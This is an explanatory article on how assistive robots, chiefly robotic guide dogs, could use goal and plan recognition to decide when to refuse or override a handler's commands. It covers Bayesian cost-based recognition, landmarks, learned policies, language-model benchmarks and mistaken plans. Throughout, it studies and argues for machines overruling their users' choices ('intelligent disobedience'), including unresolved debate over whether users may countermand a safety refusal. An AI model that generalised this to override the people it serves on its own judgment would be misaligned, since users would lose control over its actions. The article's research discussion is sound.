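# Using plan recognition to decide when a robot should override a person's plan

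## The override problem and the place of plan recognition in it

Guide dogs learn to obey their handlers, and also to disobey them in certain situations. "Hop up" tells a stalled dog to move forward, but if a car is coming, the dog ignores the command and stays at the kerb. Trainers call it intelligent disobedience when a dog departs from an instruction for the sake of the person who gave it. Robotics researchers have taken this as a model for machines that assist people. A robot that overrides a person, by preventing, replacing or refusing what the person has chosen to do, needs reason to think that the choice will end badly. To judge this, the robot often has to look beyond the person's next step to where they are going and by what route. Plan recognition is the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to infer this from what people do and say.

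A real guide dog needs to know very little of its handler's plan. The blind person decides where to go and how to get there, and the dog leads them safely along that route, according to *Access & Advocacy* from The Seeing Eye, an American guide-dog school. Dogs cannot read traffic lights, so at a crossing the handler judges the traffic by ear, according to the Israel Guide Dog Center's *How Does a Dog Know When to Cross the Street*. The handler says "forward" when the cars are running parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that turn on red or run the light, and The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs* describes how it learns to refuse until the way is clear. Even when something blocks the whole path, the dog does not choose the detour. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* on barricades has the dog lead the handler right up to the obstacle and hold the line of travel,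 because a sharp turn that the handler did not command could make them lose their bearings.

Robots now do this work, and they mostly divide it the same way. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) describes a robot that finds its way without a map while the handler gives the general direction. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids, reports a video study of blind travellers who walked with either a guide dog or a remotely operated robot dog. In both cases, the traveller and the guide found the way together.

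### The five stages

Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, asked for something more ambitious. Only about 2% of blind people work with a guide dog, they noted, and breeding, raising and training one takes up to two years and more than $50,000. They proposed a robot that could match or surpass the dog, disobedience included, and took the "hop up" case apart into five stages:

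1. Global objectives: the robot understands its standing aims, such as keeping the handler safe.
2. Local objectives: it works out what the handler wants now, which is usually to reach a particular place.
3. Plan recognition: it works out how the handler thinks that objective should come about.
4. Consistency check: it judges whether there is a conflict with the objectives.
5. Mediation: it decides what to do about the conflict. It might wait, offer another way to the same place, or ignore what the handler wants altogether.

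Mirsky and Stone propose a research agenda. They built no robot and ran no experiment, and each stage of their model requires an ability that someone would still have to develop. The model does usefully separate intelligent disobedience from other restrictions on a user. A smart wheelchair that will not drive into a wall restricts its user, but Mirsky and Stone do not count that as intelligent disobedience, because the wheelchair can do it without reasoning about where the user wants to go.

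Plan recognition needs its own stage because one destination usually has several routes to it. In the "hop up" scene, the local objective is the handler's destination, and there may be more than one crossing nearby. The destination alone doesn't show whether the handler means to use the crossing where cars come fast or a quieter one round the corner. If the robot assumes the handler plans to use the dangerous crossing, it may hold back a person who was never going to step out there, but if it assumes the safer plan, it may do nothing until the handler is already at the kerb.

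Whether plan recognition plays a part in the refusal itself depends on what the consistency check compares. In Mirsky and Stone's short list, the robot checks the instruction against the global objectives. In their fuller discussion, it checks the recognised plan against both the global and local objectives, and *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) keeps this broader version. Under the narrower version, plan recognition would contribute nothing to the refusal. A car approaching the crossing makes "forward" dangerous whatever the destination, and *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) describes a mathematical game in which an assistant that can tell harmful steps from harmless ones prevents harm without needing to know the goal. In the "hop up" scene, knowing the goal and plan lets the robot lead the handler to another crossing instead of only standing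 still.

The broader check also catches plans that are harmless but won't work. In *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) describe an intelligent cane whose user has chosen a blocked route. The plan endangers nobody, but it conflicts with the local objective because it will not get the user to the destination. In such conflicts, they would have the robot ask or explain first, and disobey only if that fails.

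### Rejecting a command and overriding a plan

Robots that refuse orders are older than the five-stage model. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, set out five tests that a command to do X must pass before a robot accepts it:

- Knowledge: does the robot know how to do X?
- Capacity: is it physically able to do X?
- Goal priority and timing: can it do X right now?
- Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do X?
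- Normative permissibility: would doing X violate any norm?

They wrote the last two as rules of logic. The robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to and has no permission to refrain. Everyone has permission to refrain from any goal that might harm someone.

In Briggs and Scheutz's demonstration, a small humanoid robot stood at the edge of a table. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no surface ahead, and it refused and gave that reason. The person repeated the command. The robot had by then stored the belief that there was no support ahead, so it rejected the command as unsafe without trying it. The person then promised to catch it. Because the safety rule allowed exceptions, the robot walked forward at the next command. Briggs and Scheutz presented this as a proof of concept and left systematic evaluation for later.

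It is less clear whether a guide robot should give way like that. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) discuss a robot guide dog that has a green light while a driver runs the red. They say in one place that the person should have no power to force the robot to proceed, and in another that users should be able to overrule a refusal made for their own safety. These positions conflict when the handler is alone at the kerb.

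All five of Briggs and Scheutz's tests concern X, not what the person will do after X, and this is where Mirsky locates the difference between command rejection and intelligent disobedience. Command rejection is the immediate decision whether to carry out one directive, while intelligent disobedience, in Mirsky's sense, extends to the plan that the directive serves. For example, a handler might ask for the next turn, which is safe but begins a route that eventually leads to a crossing the handler cannot safely use. A robot that tests commands one at a time makes the turn and refuses only at the kerb, perhaps half a kilometre down the wrong street. If the robot has recognised the plan, it can propose a different route at the corner, and the handler still gets to the destination.

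This differs from command rejection with a longer view of consequences because the robot must also predict what the handler will do next. Briggs and Scheutz's safety rule covers what a goal might lead to, and Mirsky grants that they already took the consequences of compliance into account. But the dangerous crossing is not a consequence of the turn. The handler reaches it only by continuing down the street, which depends on a plan that nobody has told the robot. The handler may, for example, mean to stop at a shop halfway along. A robot that warns at the corner must therefore act on a prediction, having seen less of the handler's behaviour than it would have seen by the kerb.

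The guide-dog analogy does not help much here either. Guide-dog schools train refusal, which is only level 2 on Mirsky's 0-to-5 scale of disobedience, and they deliberately leave the choice of route to the handler. The dogs' long safety record therefore provides little evidence about robots that propose another route.

Coman and Aha (2018), in *AI Rebel Agents*, use the broader term "rebel agents" for AI agents that can oppose the goals or plans others assign them, or the attitudes and behaviour of other agents. Mirsky and Stone treat intelligent disobedience as the altruistic kind of rebellion. Designers build it in deliberately, and it serves the handler's ends, never the robot's own.

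### One handler, three destinations, two crossings

Suppose a blind handler comes out onto the pavement of a busy road with a guide robot and heads east. A café is 100 metres ahead on the same pavement, and a station is 400 metres ahead. A pharmacy is across the road, opposite the café. The road is 10 metres wide. Crossing A is 50 metres ahead and has no signal, while crossing B is 200 metres ahead and has one.

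| Destination | Route | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Café | near pavement | 100 m |
| Station | near pavement | 400 m |
| Pharmacy | over crossing A | 110 m |
| Pharmacy | over crossing B | 310 m |

For the first 50 metres all four rows look the same to the robot.

Handlers face this choice on real streets. In its *Guide Dog Class Lecture* on street crossings, Guide Dogs for the Blind warns that crossing a busy road without traffic controls can be dangerous even at a marked crosswalk, and that it is often worth walking a few extra blocks to a safer intersection. The school also suggests asking for help, which makes the handler's plan harder for the robot to recognize. A handler who intends to find a passer-by at A and cross holding their arm makes the same movements, up to the kerb, as one who intends to cross there alone.

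The goal is the state the handler wants to bring about, such as being at the pharmacy. The plan is the sequence of actions the handler intends to take to get there, here walking to A, crossing, and walking on to the door. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) defines these terms formally. A planning problem consists of a set of facts, the facts that hold at the start, the available actions, and the facts that make up the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. Crossing at A requires being at its near kerb and ends with being at its far kerb. A plan is any sequence of actions that leads from the start to a state where the goal holds, with each action's preconditions met when it is taken. A planner is a program that searches for such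 a sequence.

Each action also has a non-negative cost. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and an optimal plan has the lowest total. If cost means metres walked, the optimal plan for the pharmacy goes over A, which costs 110 against 310 for B. If crossing without a signal adds 250, A costs 360 and B becomes optimal. Both sets of costs are reasonable, but the robot needs the costs as the handler sees them to predict what the handler will do, and the real hazard to judge whether the plan is wise. If it uses the real hazard for both, it will predict that the handler will take the route it would have chosen itself, and will seldom find anything to correct.

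Ramírez and Geffner describe plan recognition as planning in reverse. A planner starts from a goal and looks for a plan, whereas a recogniser, the program that does the recognising, starts from part of a plan and looks for the goal and the rest. Its answer usually takes the form of a posterior, the probability of a goal or plan after the observations are taken into account. Bayes' rule gives it for a goal G and observed actions O:

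P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G)

P(G) is the prior probability of the goal, before the robot has seen anything. P(O | G) is the probability of seeing those actions if G is the goal, and inference methods differ mainly in how they obtain it. The constant α scales the results so that they add up to 1 over all candidate goals.

In their tutorial *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026) distinguish goal recognition, which estimates P(G | O), from plan recognition, which estimates P(π | O) for a complete plan π. The literature uses the names loosely, and they note that Ramírez and Geffner's first work on "plan recognition" was actually goal recognition. The difference matters a great deal when a robot is deciding whether to override a person's plan, because the same goal probability can come from different plans. Suppose the robot gives the pharmacy a posterior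 of 0.9, which could be 0.8 for the route over A and 0.1 for the route over B, or the reverse. In the first case the robot has reason to speak up before the person reaches A, but in the second it would probably be interrupting someone who is already taking the sensible route.

How much a robot can learn from an observation depends on why the person produced it. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) borrows two terms from Cohen, Perrault and Allen: keyhole recognition, where the recogniser only watches the person act, and intended recognition, where the person arranges their actions so as to be understood. A guide robot's handler provides evidence of both kinds. Saying "Forward" or the name of a shop is a message to the robot. A handler who slows down near crossing A isn't sending a message, and may be about to cross or may be listening to the traffic to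 judge how far along the street they have come. A robot that takes the pause for a request to cross has mistaken a keyhole observation for an intended one. Kautz's theory covers keyhole recognition of correct plans by an observer with complete knowledge of the domain. A guide robot never has complete knowledge, and the plans it might need to override are incorrect ones.

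## Inferring the goal from observed actions

To infer where a handler is going, a recogniser needs information about what someone would do on the way to each possible destination. A builder can write this information by hand, compute it with a planner, reduce it to a few facts that every route shares, have a program learn it by trial and error, or rely on what a language model has learned from text. These methods require different things from the builder and fail in different circumstances.

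### Plan libraries

A plan library is a hand-written catalogue of goals and the steps that lead to them. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) traces the idea to a theory that Henry Kautz and James Allen published in 1986. Each top-level plan breaks down into smaller plans and then into single actions, and the recogniser searches for top-level plans that explain all the actions it has observed.

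Kautz illustrates this with a library of four activities: hiking (going to the woods), hunting (getting a gun and going to the woods), cashing a cheque (going to a bank), and robbing a bank (getting a gun and going to a bank). If the recogniser sees someone get a gun, it can't yet infer what the person is doing, because the library lists what each activity involves, not what each action implies. Kautz adds the assumption that every action belongs to some activity in the library, so the person must be hunting or robbing a bank. If the person then goes to a bank, a further assumption, that the actions belong to as few activities as possible, leaves only the robbery.

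The conclusion that the person is planning a robbery is wrong about anyone who cashes a cheque on the way to a hunting trip. Kautz knew this, and his theory does allow the recogniser to reach the innocent explanation once it has the information that there is no robbery, but a robot that might intervene needs that explanation earlier. Kautz also concedes that a probabilistic method has an advantage because it can account for some plans being more common than others. Later library methods added probabilities.

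The harder problem is that a library may lack the plan the person is using. Albrecht and Stone point this out, and add that libraries are tedious to write. Ramírez and Geffner (2016), in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing*, wrote libraries for four tactics of an opposing robot soccer team. These could account for a player running forward and then kicking, but not for a player that turned towards another player between running and kicking. Kautz recommends libraries for stereotypical behaviour, where a designer can list every way of reaching a goal in advance. That may be realistic for cooking pasta, but for walking to a pharmacy, the designer would have to think of both crossings, the detour round the roadworks and the stop at the cash machine.

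### Letting a planner produce the plans

Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a planner. The builder describes the starting situation and the available actions and lists the possible goals, and the planner works out how to reach each one. A goal stays on the list if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the right order. Other actions may come in between, so the observer need not have seen every action. In their example, a person starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees the person go from A to B and later from F to G. Optimal routes to I and K include both moves, but no optimal route to C does, so C comes off the list.

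The planner can check this without being modified to handle observations. Ramírez and Geffner add a marker fact for each observed action, which becomes true only when that action happens after all the earlier observed ones. They then compare the cost of reaching the goal with the cost of reaching the goal and all the markers. If the two costs are equal, the observed actions were not a detour.

In navigation tests, there were about 11 possible destinations and 16 moves in a typical route. Observing two of those moves narrowed the possibilities to two destinations on average. The exact calculation took almost 40 minutes per problem, but a faster planner that looked for good plans, not necessarily optimal ones, took about a second and gave mostly the same results.

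However, a single inefficient step rules out a goal. On the street with the two crossings, if the recogniser ranks routes by distance alone, a handler who walks past crossing A towards the safer crossing B has left the only optimal route to the pharmacy, so the recogniser rules the pharmacy out. If it also penalises the danger at A enough to make B optimal, it keeps the pharmacy as a possible goal for the careful handler. But it rules the pharmacy out when a handler steps off the kerb at A, which is when the robot most needs to identify their destination.

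### From costs to probabilities

Ramírez and Geffner fixed this in 2010 by ranking the goals instead of striking them out. For each goal G and observed actions O, the planner now solves two problems:

- c(G, O) is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that contains the observed actions in order.
- c(G, ¬O) is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not.

The marker fact for the last observed action becomes true only if that action and all the earlier observed actions have happened. The planner can therefore look for one plan that reaches the goal G with this marker true and another that reaches G with it false.

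The method then assumes that people are exponentially less likely to follow a plan the more it costs:

P(O | G) = α′ · exp(−β · c(G, O))

P(¬O | G) = α′ · exp(−β · c(G, ¬O))

Every plan either contains the observed actions or does not, so these two probabilities must add up to 1. That determines α′:

P(O | G) = exp(−β · c(G, O)) / [exp(−β · c(G, O)) + exp(−β · c(G, ¬O))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(−β · c(G, O)) gives

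P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [c(G, ¬O) − c(G, O)]))

This likelihood is the logistic function of β times the second cost minus the first. It is 0.5 when the two costs are equal, approaches 1 when avoiding the observed actions would have cost much more, and approaches 0 when the observed actions were a high-cost detour. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with the prior for each goal.

The constant β expresses how rational the observer assumes the person to be, where a rational person prefers low-cost plans. At β = 0, cost makes no difference, every likelihood is 0.5, and watching the person reveals nothing about their goal. At a very high β, the observer expects the person almost never to take a higher-cost plan when a lower-cost one would achieve the same goal. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) models the same choice with weights. An observer who believes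 a person is rational gives more weight to shorter plans, while an observer without that belief can weight all plans equally. The value of β also depends on the unit of cost. A β that suits costs in tens of metres is ten times too large for costs in metres.

Suppose that on another day the handler starts at a corner where they can go left or right, and turns left. The three destinations have equal priors, and β is 1. Costs are in invented units of effort, not metres.

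| Goal | Cheapest plan with the left turn | Cheapest plan without it | Likelihood | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pharmacy | 10 | 12 | 0.881 | 0.617 |
| Café | 9 | 9 | 0.500 | 0.350 |
| Station | 14 | 11 | 0.047 | 0.033 |

The difference is 12 − 10 = 2 for the pharmacy, 0 for the café, and −3 for the station. The pharmacy's likelihood is therefore 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881. The three likelihoods add up to 1.428, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors.

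The 2009 test would have kept both the pharmacy and the café, since turning left is optimal for either, but it could not have ranked them. The 2010 formula ranks the pharmacy higher because someone going to the café could just as well have turned right. The café is the nearest of the three, but this doesn't raise its ranking because the formula only compares plans for the same goal. If handlers tend to choose nearby places, the priors have to reflect that.

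At β = 0.1 the posteriors are nearly equal, at 0.373, 0.339 and 0.288. However high β is, the pharmacy's posterior never exceeds two thirds, because the café's likelihood stays at 0.5. A robot that must be 90% sure has to watch for longer or ask. The priors matter more than β here. If the handler goes to the café on 60% of walks and to each of the other places on 20%, the same left turn gives the café a posterior of 0.618 and the pharmacy 0.363.

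The formula also relies on an approximation, which Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge. It represents all the plans that contain the observed actions by the lowest-cost one, and does the same for all the plans that don't. Suppose four routes to the café have the same cost and only one starts with a left turn. A handler choosing among them at random would turn left a quarter of the time, but the formula still gives 0.5. Using 0.25 instead would raise the pharmacy's posterior from 0.617 to 0.748. On a street grid, where many routes have the same length, this approximation could easily matter more than the choice of β.

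Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six domains. In one, the recogniser had to tell which of 20 words someone was spelling with lettered blocks. With an optimal planner, the true word was always among the goals tied for most likely, but an average of six words tied when the recogniser saw a tenth of the actions, and 1.13 when it saw all of them. Each recognition problem required solving 40 planning problems, which took 20 to 35 minutes. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found needed less than a minute, but even with every action visible, the true word was among the most likely in only 73% of problems. These times are little help in estimating how long a guide robot would need, because finding the shortest route to a handful of places on a map is much easier than stacking blocks. With the optimal planner, the recogniser took under two seconds to tell which of two activities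 a student was doing from their movements around a campus.

Seeing too little of the walk is a more serious problem. In another of their examples, a person crosses a grid towards one of six destinations, A to F, and reaches E by a roundabout path. After three steps, A, B and C are the most likely destinations. After seven, C and D are. E becomes the single most likely destination only after eleven. A robot that acted on the most likely destination after three or seven steps would have chosen the wrong one.

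### Landmarks

Running a planner twice for every goal whenever the handler moves can be slow. Ramon Fraga Pereira, Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi developed a faster method based on landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point. Every route to the pharmacy includes the far pavement, so being there is a landmark for that goal. Being on crossing A isn't a landmark, because the handler could use crossing B.

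*The More the Merrier?!* (2020) describes two ways of scoring a goal. The goal completion heuristic divides the number of landmarks the person has achieved by the total number for that goal. The uniqueness heuristic gives more weight to landmarks that few goals share. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) defines a landmark's uniqueness as its inverse frequency, so a landmark shared by all three destinations would count 1/3, and one that belongs only to the pharmacy would count 1.

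The builder can extract the landmarks in advance, so the robot only has to count them during the walk. The counts can also be used to filter the goals, so that the planner runs only for those that score well. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, the landmark heuristics always find the true goal, whether used alone or as a filter.

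However, the scores are not probabilities, and they can mislead on a street. Suppose the café's landmarks are the 50-metre point, the café door and being inside the café, and the station's are the 50-metre point, the café door, the 200-metre point and the station entrance. When a handler heading for the station has walked 150 metres and is well past the café, the café scores 2/3 and the station 2/4. Weighting by uniqueness still leaves the café ahead, at 0.45 to 0.29. The ratio favours goals that are nearly complete and doesn't fall when the person walks away from them. Adding landmarks makes this worse. With one every ten metres, the simple ratio would keep the café ahead until the handler was 380 metres along, 20 metres short of the station. The planner's costs don't have this problem, because walking past the café and back has a higher cost than stopping there.

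Landmarks also can't show which crossing the handler means to use, because they are by definition what all plans for a goal have in common.

### Policies learned for each goal

A planner depends on the accuracy of the description of the world that someone has written for it. In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022) wanted to avoid both writing this description and planning during the walk. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. For each goal, they had a program learn a separate Q-function, a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each state. Reaching the goal earned 100 and everything else earned nothing. Each step of delay reduced the value of a reward by a tenth, so actions that lead quickly to the goal get high values.

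All of this happens before the recogniser meets anyone. To recognise a goal, it looks up the observed actions in each goal's table. Amado and colleagues tried three ways of comparing them:

- Add up the values of the observed actions.
- Turn the table into probabilities for each action and measure how far these diverge from what the person did, using a standard measure called KL divergence.
- Find the first moment at which the person does something that would be very improbable for that goal.

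Amado and colleagues tested this method on block stacking, the Tower of Hanoi and movement on a grid. They used 30 basic problems, each with four goals chosen to be hard to tell apart. Each problem came in seven versions with different amounts of missing or wrong observations, making 210 in all. The method did about as well as a leading planning-based recogniser on the standard problems and better on the noisy ones. It also needed little training. They stopped training before the tables had settled, when the tables were still poor guides to reaching the goals but good enough to tell them apart.

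Mirsky, in *Bad AI, Good AI*, presents this work as a contribution to the guide robot challenge, under the heading of reasoning about other agents' goals. The tests are still far from real conditions on a pavement. The tables show how a reward-seeking program gets to the pharmacy, and a blind person with a familiar route may get there differently. Adding a new shop also requires more training, and *ODGR* (2024) singles out this dependence on a predefined set of goals. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition*, trained one network that takes the goal as an input, so it can score every candidate. They used it to work out which simulated agents were cooperating and on what, with every action visible. This removes the need for separate tables, but the candidates still come from a fixed list.

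### Language models

A language model needs neither a planner nor training on the task to infer a person's goal. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, May 2026) compares four models, given no examples, with the landmark method: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.5-9B. The problems came from four standard planning domains: block stacking, a campus, deliveries by truck, and robots moving containers at a dock. They had 14 or 15 possible goals on average.

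The prompt contained a formal description of the domain, the starting situation, the possible goals and the observed actions. The model had to score each possible goal so that the scores added up to 1, name the goal or goals with the top score, and then explain its answer. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those named. The table shows the percentage of correct answers across all four domains, with 429 problems at each of the first four levels and 163 at the last.

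| Actions seen | Landmarks | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 44.8 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 44.3 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 59.4 | 68.5 | 37.1 | 31.9 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 69.0 | 76.7 | 45.5 | 36.4 | 6.8 |
| 70% | 87.4 | 85.6 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 21.2 |
| 100% | 98.8 | 96.9 | 78.5 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

GPT-4o was no better at inferring the goal after seeing all the actions than after seeing a tenth of them. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it was relying on general knowledge of which goals are plausible and failing to use the evidence. GPT-OSS did use the evidence, and had nearly caught up with the landmark method once it had seen all the actions.

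The first row overstates how well the language models did, because naming several goals makes it easier to include the right one. At 10%, GPT-OSS named 4.9 goals on average and the landmark method 1.3. Gusmão and colleagues also report precision, which gives half credit for naming the right goal among two, a third for naming it among three, and so on. The landmark method had higher precision at 10% (39.4% to 27.6%), and GPT-OSS had higher precision at 100% (94.2% to 89.1%). GPT-5.4's accuracy fell between 10% and 30% because it went from naming 4.6 goals to naming 2.0 and often dropped the right one. In one problem it reduced the possibilities to four goals, including the true one, and then chose a wrong one. If a robot may override someone based on the result, choosing a wrong goal is worse than keeping all four.

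The small GPT-OSS beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time. The prompt asked for scores before any explanation, so that the explanation couldn't influence them. But GPT-OSS produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, against about 1,200 for GPT-5.4, so it probably did most of its reasoning before it wrote down any scores. If so, GPT-5.4 might do much better if it also reasoned before scoring, which Gusmão and colleagues leave for future tests. Longer output didn't ensure better results, since Qwen wrote even more and often returned no answer.

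The prompt also omitted that the list of actions might have gaps. Qwen sometimes labeled the sequence impossible and stopped. GPT-OSS ignored the gaps in one problem, and in another it stopped its analysis and gave every goal the same score. A better prompt could fix some of these errors. Separately, GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores, for example by stating that no goal involved a certain block when several did. If a robot read such an explanation to its handler, the reason it gave would have played no part in its conclusion.

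Results also varied a lot by domain. On the campus problems, which have only two possible goals and short plans, GPT-4o was right every time and GPT-5.4 at least 93% of the time. Inferring which of three likely destinations a handler is heading for is more like those problems than the dockyard ones, where GPT-4o was right 25% of the time when it saw every action. The language models' slowness is a more serious drawback. The landmark method took under five seconds per problem, while GPT-5.4 took about 16 seconds and GPT-OSS, running on the researchers' own modest hardware, took around two minutes.

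### Missing observations

All of these methods can work when some actions go unobserved. The planning methods only require that a plan contain the observed actions in order, and the planner fills in the rest. With learned tables, a missing action means one fewer value to look up. Missing actions affect the landmark method more, because a landmark that the person reached unobserved doesn't count towards the score.

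Wrong observations are harder for a planner to handle. If the robot mistakes a stumble for a left turn, every plan it considers must include a left turn. Ramírez and Geffner's faster 2009 planner could leave an observation unexplained, though this made the match worse. Albrecht and Stone mention a later probabilistic version by Sohrabi and colleagues that allows for unreliable observations. Errors affect the learned tables less, since one misread action among many changes the total only a little.

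A guide robot holds on to its handler, so it will rarely miss a turn, but it hasn't seen the rest of the walk. Both Ramírez and Geffner, and Gusmão and colleagues, picked the visible actions in their tests at random from the whole plan, so "10% of actions" can include the last one. A robot at a corner early in the walk has only the first 10%, which will usually reveal less about the goal. The rows for low percentages in the table above therefore probably overstate how well a robot could infer the goal in time for an early warning.

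### A goal that changes midway

Most recognisers assume the person keeps the same goal throughout. Albrecht and Stone list 30 entries for plan recognition methods and mark only seven as allowing for behaviour that changes.

Suppose the handler sets out for the station, decides at the 200-metre point to have coffee first, and turns back towards the café, which is 100 metres from the start. The shortest route to the café that fits what the robot has seen is 300 metres, 200 out and 100 back, which is 200 more than going straight there. For the station, each metre the handler walks back adds two to the total. After 50 metres back, the detour has added 100 metres to the station route, compared with 200 to the café route. With equal priors, the 2010 formula therefore ranks the station first until the handler has walked back the full 100 metres and reached the café door, whatever the value of β.

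A simple remedy is to restart the inference from the place where the handler turned round. The café is then the most likely goal from the first step back. But the robot discards everything it saw before, so a handler who has only gone back for a dropped glove now looks like someone going to the café. Giving observations less weight as they age is a compromise. Albrecht and Stone describe a program that did something like this to follow changes in players' style in a strategy game.

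Eliminating goals is risky here too. *Domain Independent Goal Recognition* criticises Ramírez and Geffner's approach for never reconsidering a goal it has eliminated. Ranking goals at least leaves an unlikely one some probability, so it can recover.

A second errand can look like a change of mind, even though the handler may have meant all along to have coffee and then catch the train. A planner can account for this if each pair of destinations is listed as a separate goal, but three destinations already make three possible pairs, and the list grows quickly as destinations are added.

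### A goal that is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, so an unlisted goal gets none, whatever the person does. Kautz notes that his plan library relies on the same assumption, that the known plans are the only ones.

In the left-turn example, if the robot's list of goals omits the pharmacy, perhaps because it opened last week, the café's posterior rises from 0.350 to 0.913. The likelihoods for the café and the station are still 0.500 and 0.047. The robot has learned nothing new about the café, and a handler going there would turn left only half the time. Yet a robot that acts at 90% would now act, even though the handler is going somewhere else.

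The raw likelihoods can help detect when the person's goal is missing from the list, because they don't depend on what else is on it. If none of them is high, nothing on the list explains the person's behaviour well. A builder could also add an entry for "somewhere else". If it had a likelihood of 0.5 and the same prior as the other two, it would lower the café's probability to 0.477. The 0.5 is a guess, though, since nobody can compute the optimal route to an unknown place.

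Both a plan library and the 2009 filter can return no match, as the library did for the soccer player who turned before kicking. That result is useful, but either an unlisted goal or a small detour from a listed one can cause it. A language model could in principle suggest destinations that nobody thought to list, but Gusmão and colleagues gave their models a fixed list, so their results don't show whether a model would suggest the right ones.

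## Inferring the plan and finding where it fails

The recognisers described so far assume that people act more or less efficiently, but a plan that a robot should override is usually a mistaken one. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a maze puzzle in which a player tries to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The player uses a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, but has no way to open the second and so can never reach the gem. People who watched this picked red as the goal as soon as the first door opened. A standard recogniser, which assumes that people choose good actions apart from some random noise, lowered the probability of red at that moment and raised that of yellow, the only gem within reach without a key, because it treated the player's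 mistake as evidence that the player had never wanted the red gem.

Recognisers built on planners, such as Ramírez and Geffner's, have the same problem. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that these recognisers assume the goal is always achievable. Once the player has wasted the key, no plan leads to the red gem, so the planner has nothing to compare.

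Adding more noise doesn't solve this. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses the noise model and notes that it can account for unsystematic deviations. But a handler who wrongly thinks that crossing A has a signal will choose A every day. To predict that, a recogniser needs a model of where the mistake comes from. Researchers have mainly modelled two sources of mistakes, false beliefs and not thinking far enough ahead.

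### Plans as beliefs

Under the formal definition given earlier, a plan is a sequence of actions that really does lead to the goal, so a plan that fails is not a plan at all. Pollack (1986), in *A Model of Plan Inference*, instead treats a plan as a state of mind. Suppose someone wants to know how their friend Kathy is feeling and means to phone the hospital and ask for her room. If Kathy has already gone home, the call won't work, but the caller still has a plan. On Pollack's account, a person has a plan if they:

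- believe they can carry out each action,
- believe that the actions together will achieve the goal,
- believe that each action plays a part in this, and
- intend to carry out the actions for that purpose.

An observer can then compare these beliefs with its own. Pollack's example is a computer user who wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to make the file readable by faculty only. If the system has no such setting, the plan is unexecutable. If the setting exists but Tom is the system manager, the plan is ill-formed. The user can apply the setting, but Tom can still read the file because file permissions don't restrict the system manager. A plan is incoherent if the observer can't find any reason the person would expect it to work, as when someone asks how to stand on their head because they want to talk to Kathy.

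The observer tells an ill-formed plan from an incoherent one by looking for a belief that would explain the mistake. It starts from its own belief that the setting keeps out anyone who is neither on the faculty nor the system manager. One inference rule attributes this whole belief to the user, who must then be wrong about Tom's job. Another attributes the belief with a condition missing, so the user may know Tom's job but not that system managers can read everything. The two explanations call for different replies. If the user already knows that Tom is on the faculty, neither explanation works, and the plan is incoherent.

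The same distinction applies at crossing A. One handler may believe that A has a signal, while another may know that it has none but believe that drivers on this road stop for pedestrians. Telling the second handler that there is no signal would not correct their belief about drivers.

Pollack built a small demonstration program, SPIRIT, which answered a few questions about computer mail. It had two advantages over a guide robot. Its users typed in what they wanted and how they meant to get it, so SPIRIT had little of the plan left to infer. Pollack also had the program treat its own beliefs as complete and correct, which may be reasonable for software that answers questions about a mail system, but a robot's beliefs about the street it is on can be wrong.

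### Planning from the other person's beliefs

A robot that watches someone walk has to generate the person's plan itself, and the plan has to make sense to that person. *Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses an epistemic planner, which tracks what people believe as well as what is true. The recogniser has one description of the world as the observer believes it to be and another as the observer thinks the person sees it. The planner searches for plans that contain the observed actions and leave the person believing they have reached the goal. The recogniser then ranks the goals with Ramírez and Geffner's cost comparison.

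In one of their examples, Alice buys a cake and sets off for a party, but has the wrong address. Her plan works in her description of the world but fails in the observer's, which makes it ill-formed in Pollack's sense. The observer can detect this as soon as she heads for the wrong street, while there is still time to help. If she instead threw the cake away after buying it, her plan for getting a cake to the party would fail in both descriptions, so it would be incoherent.

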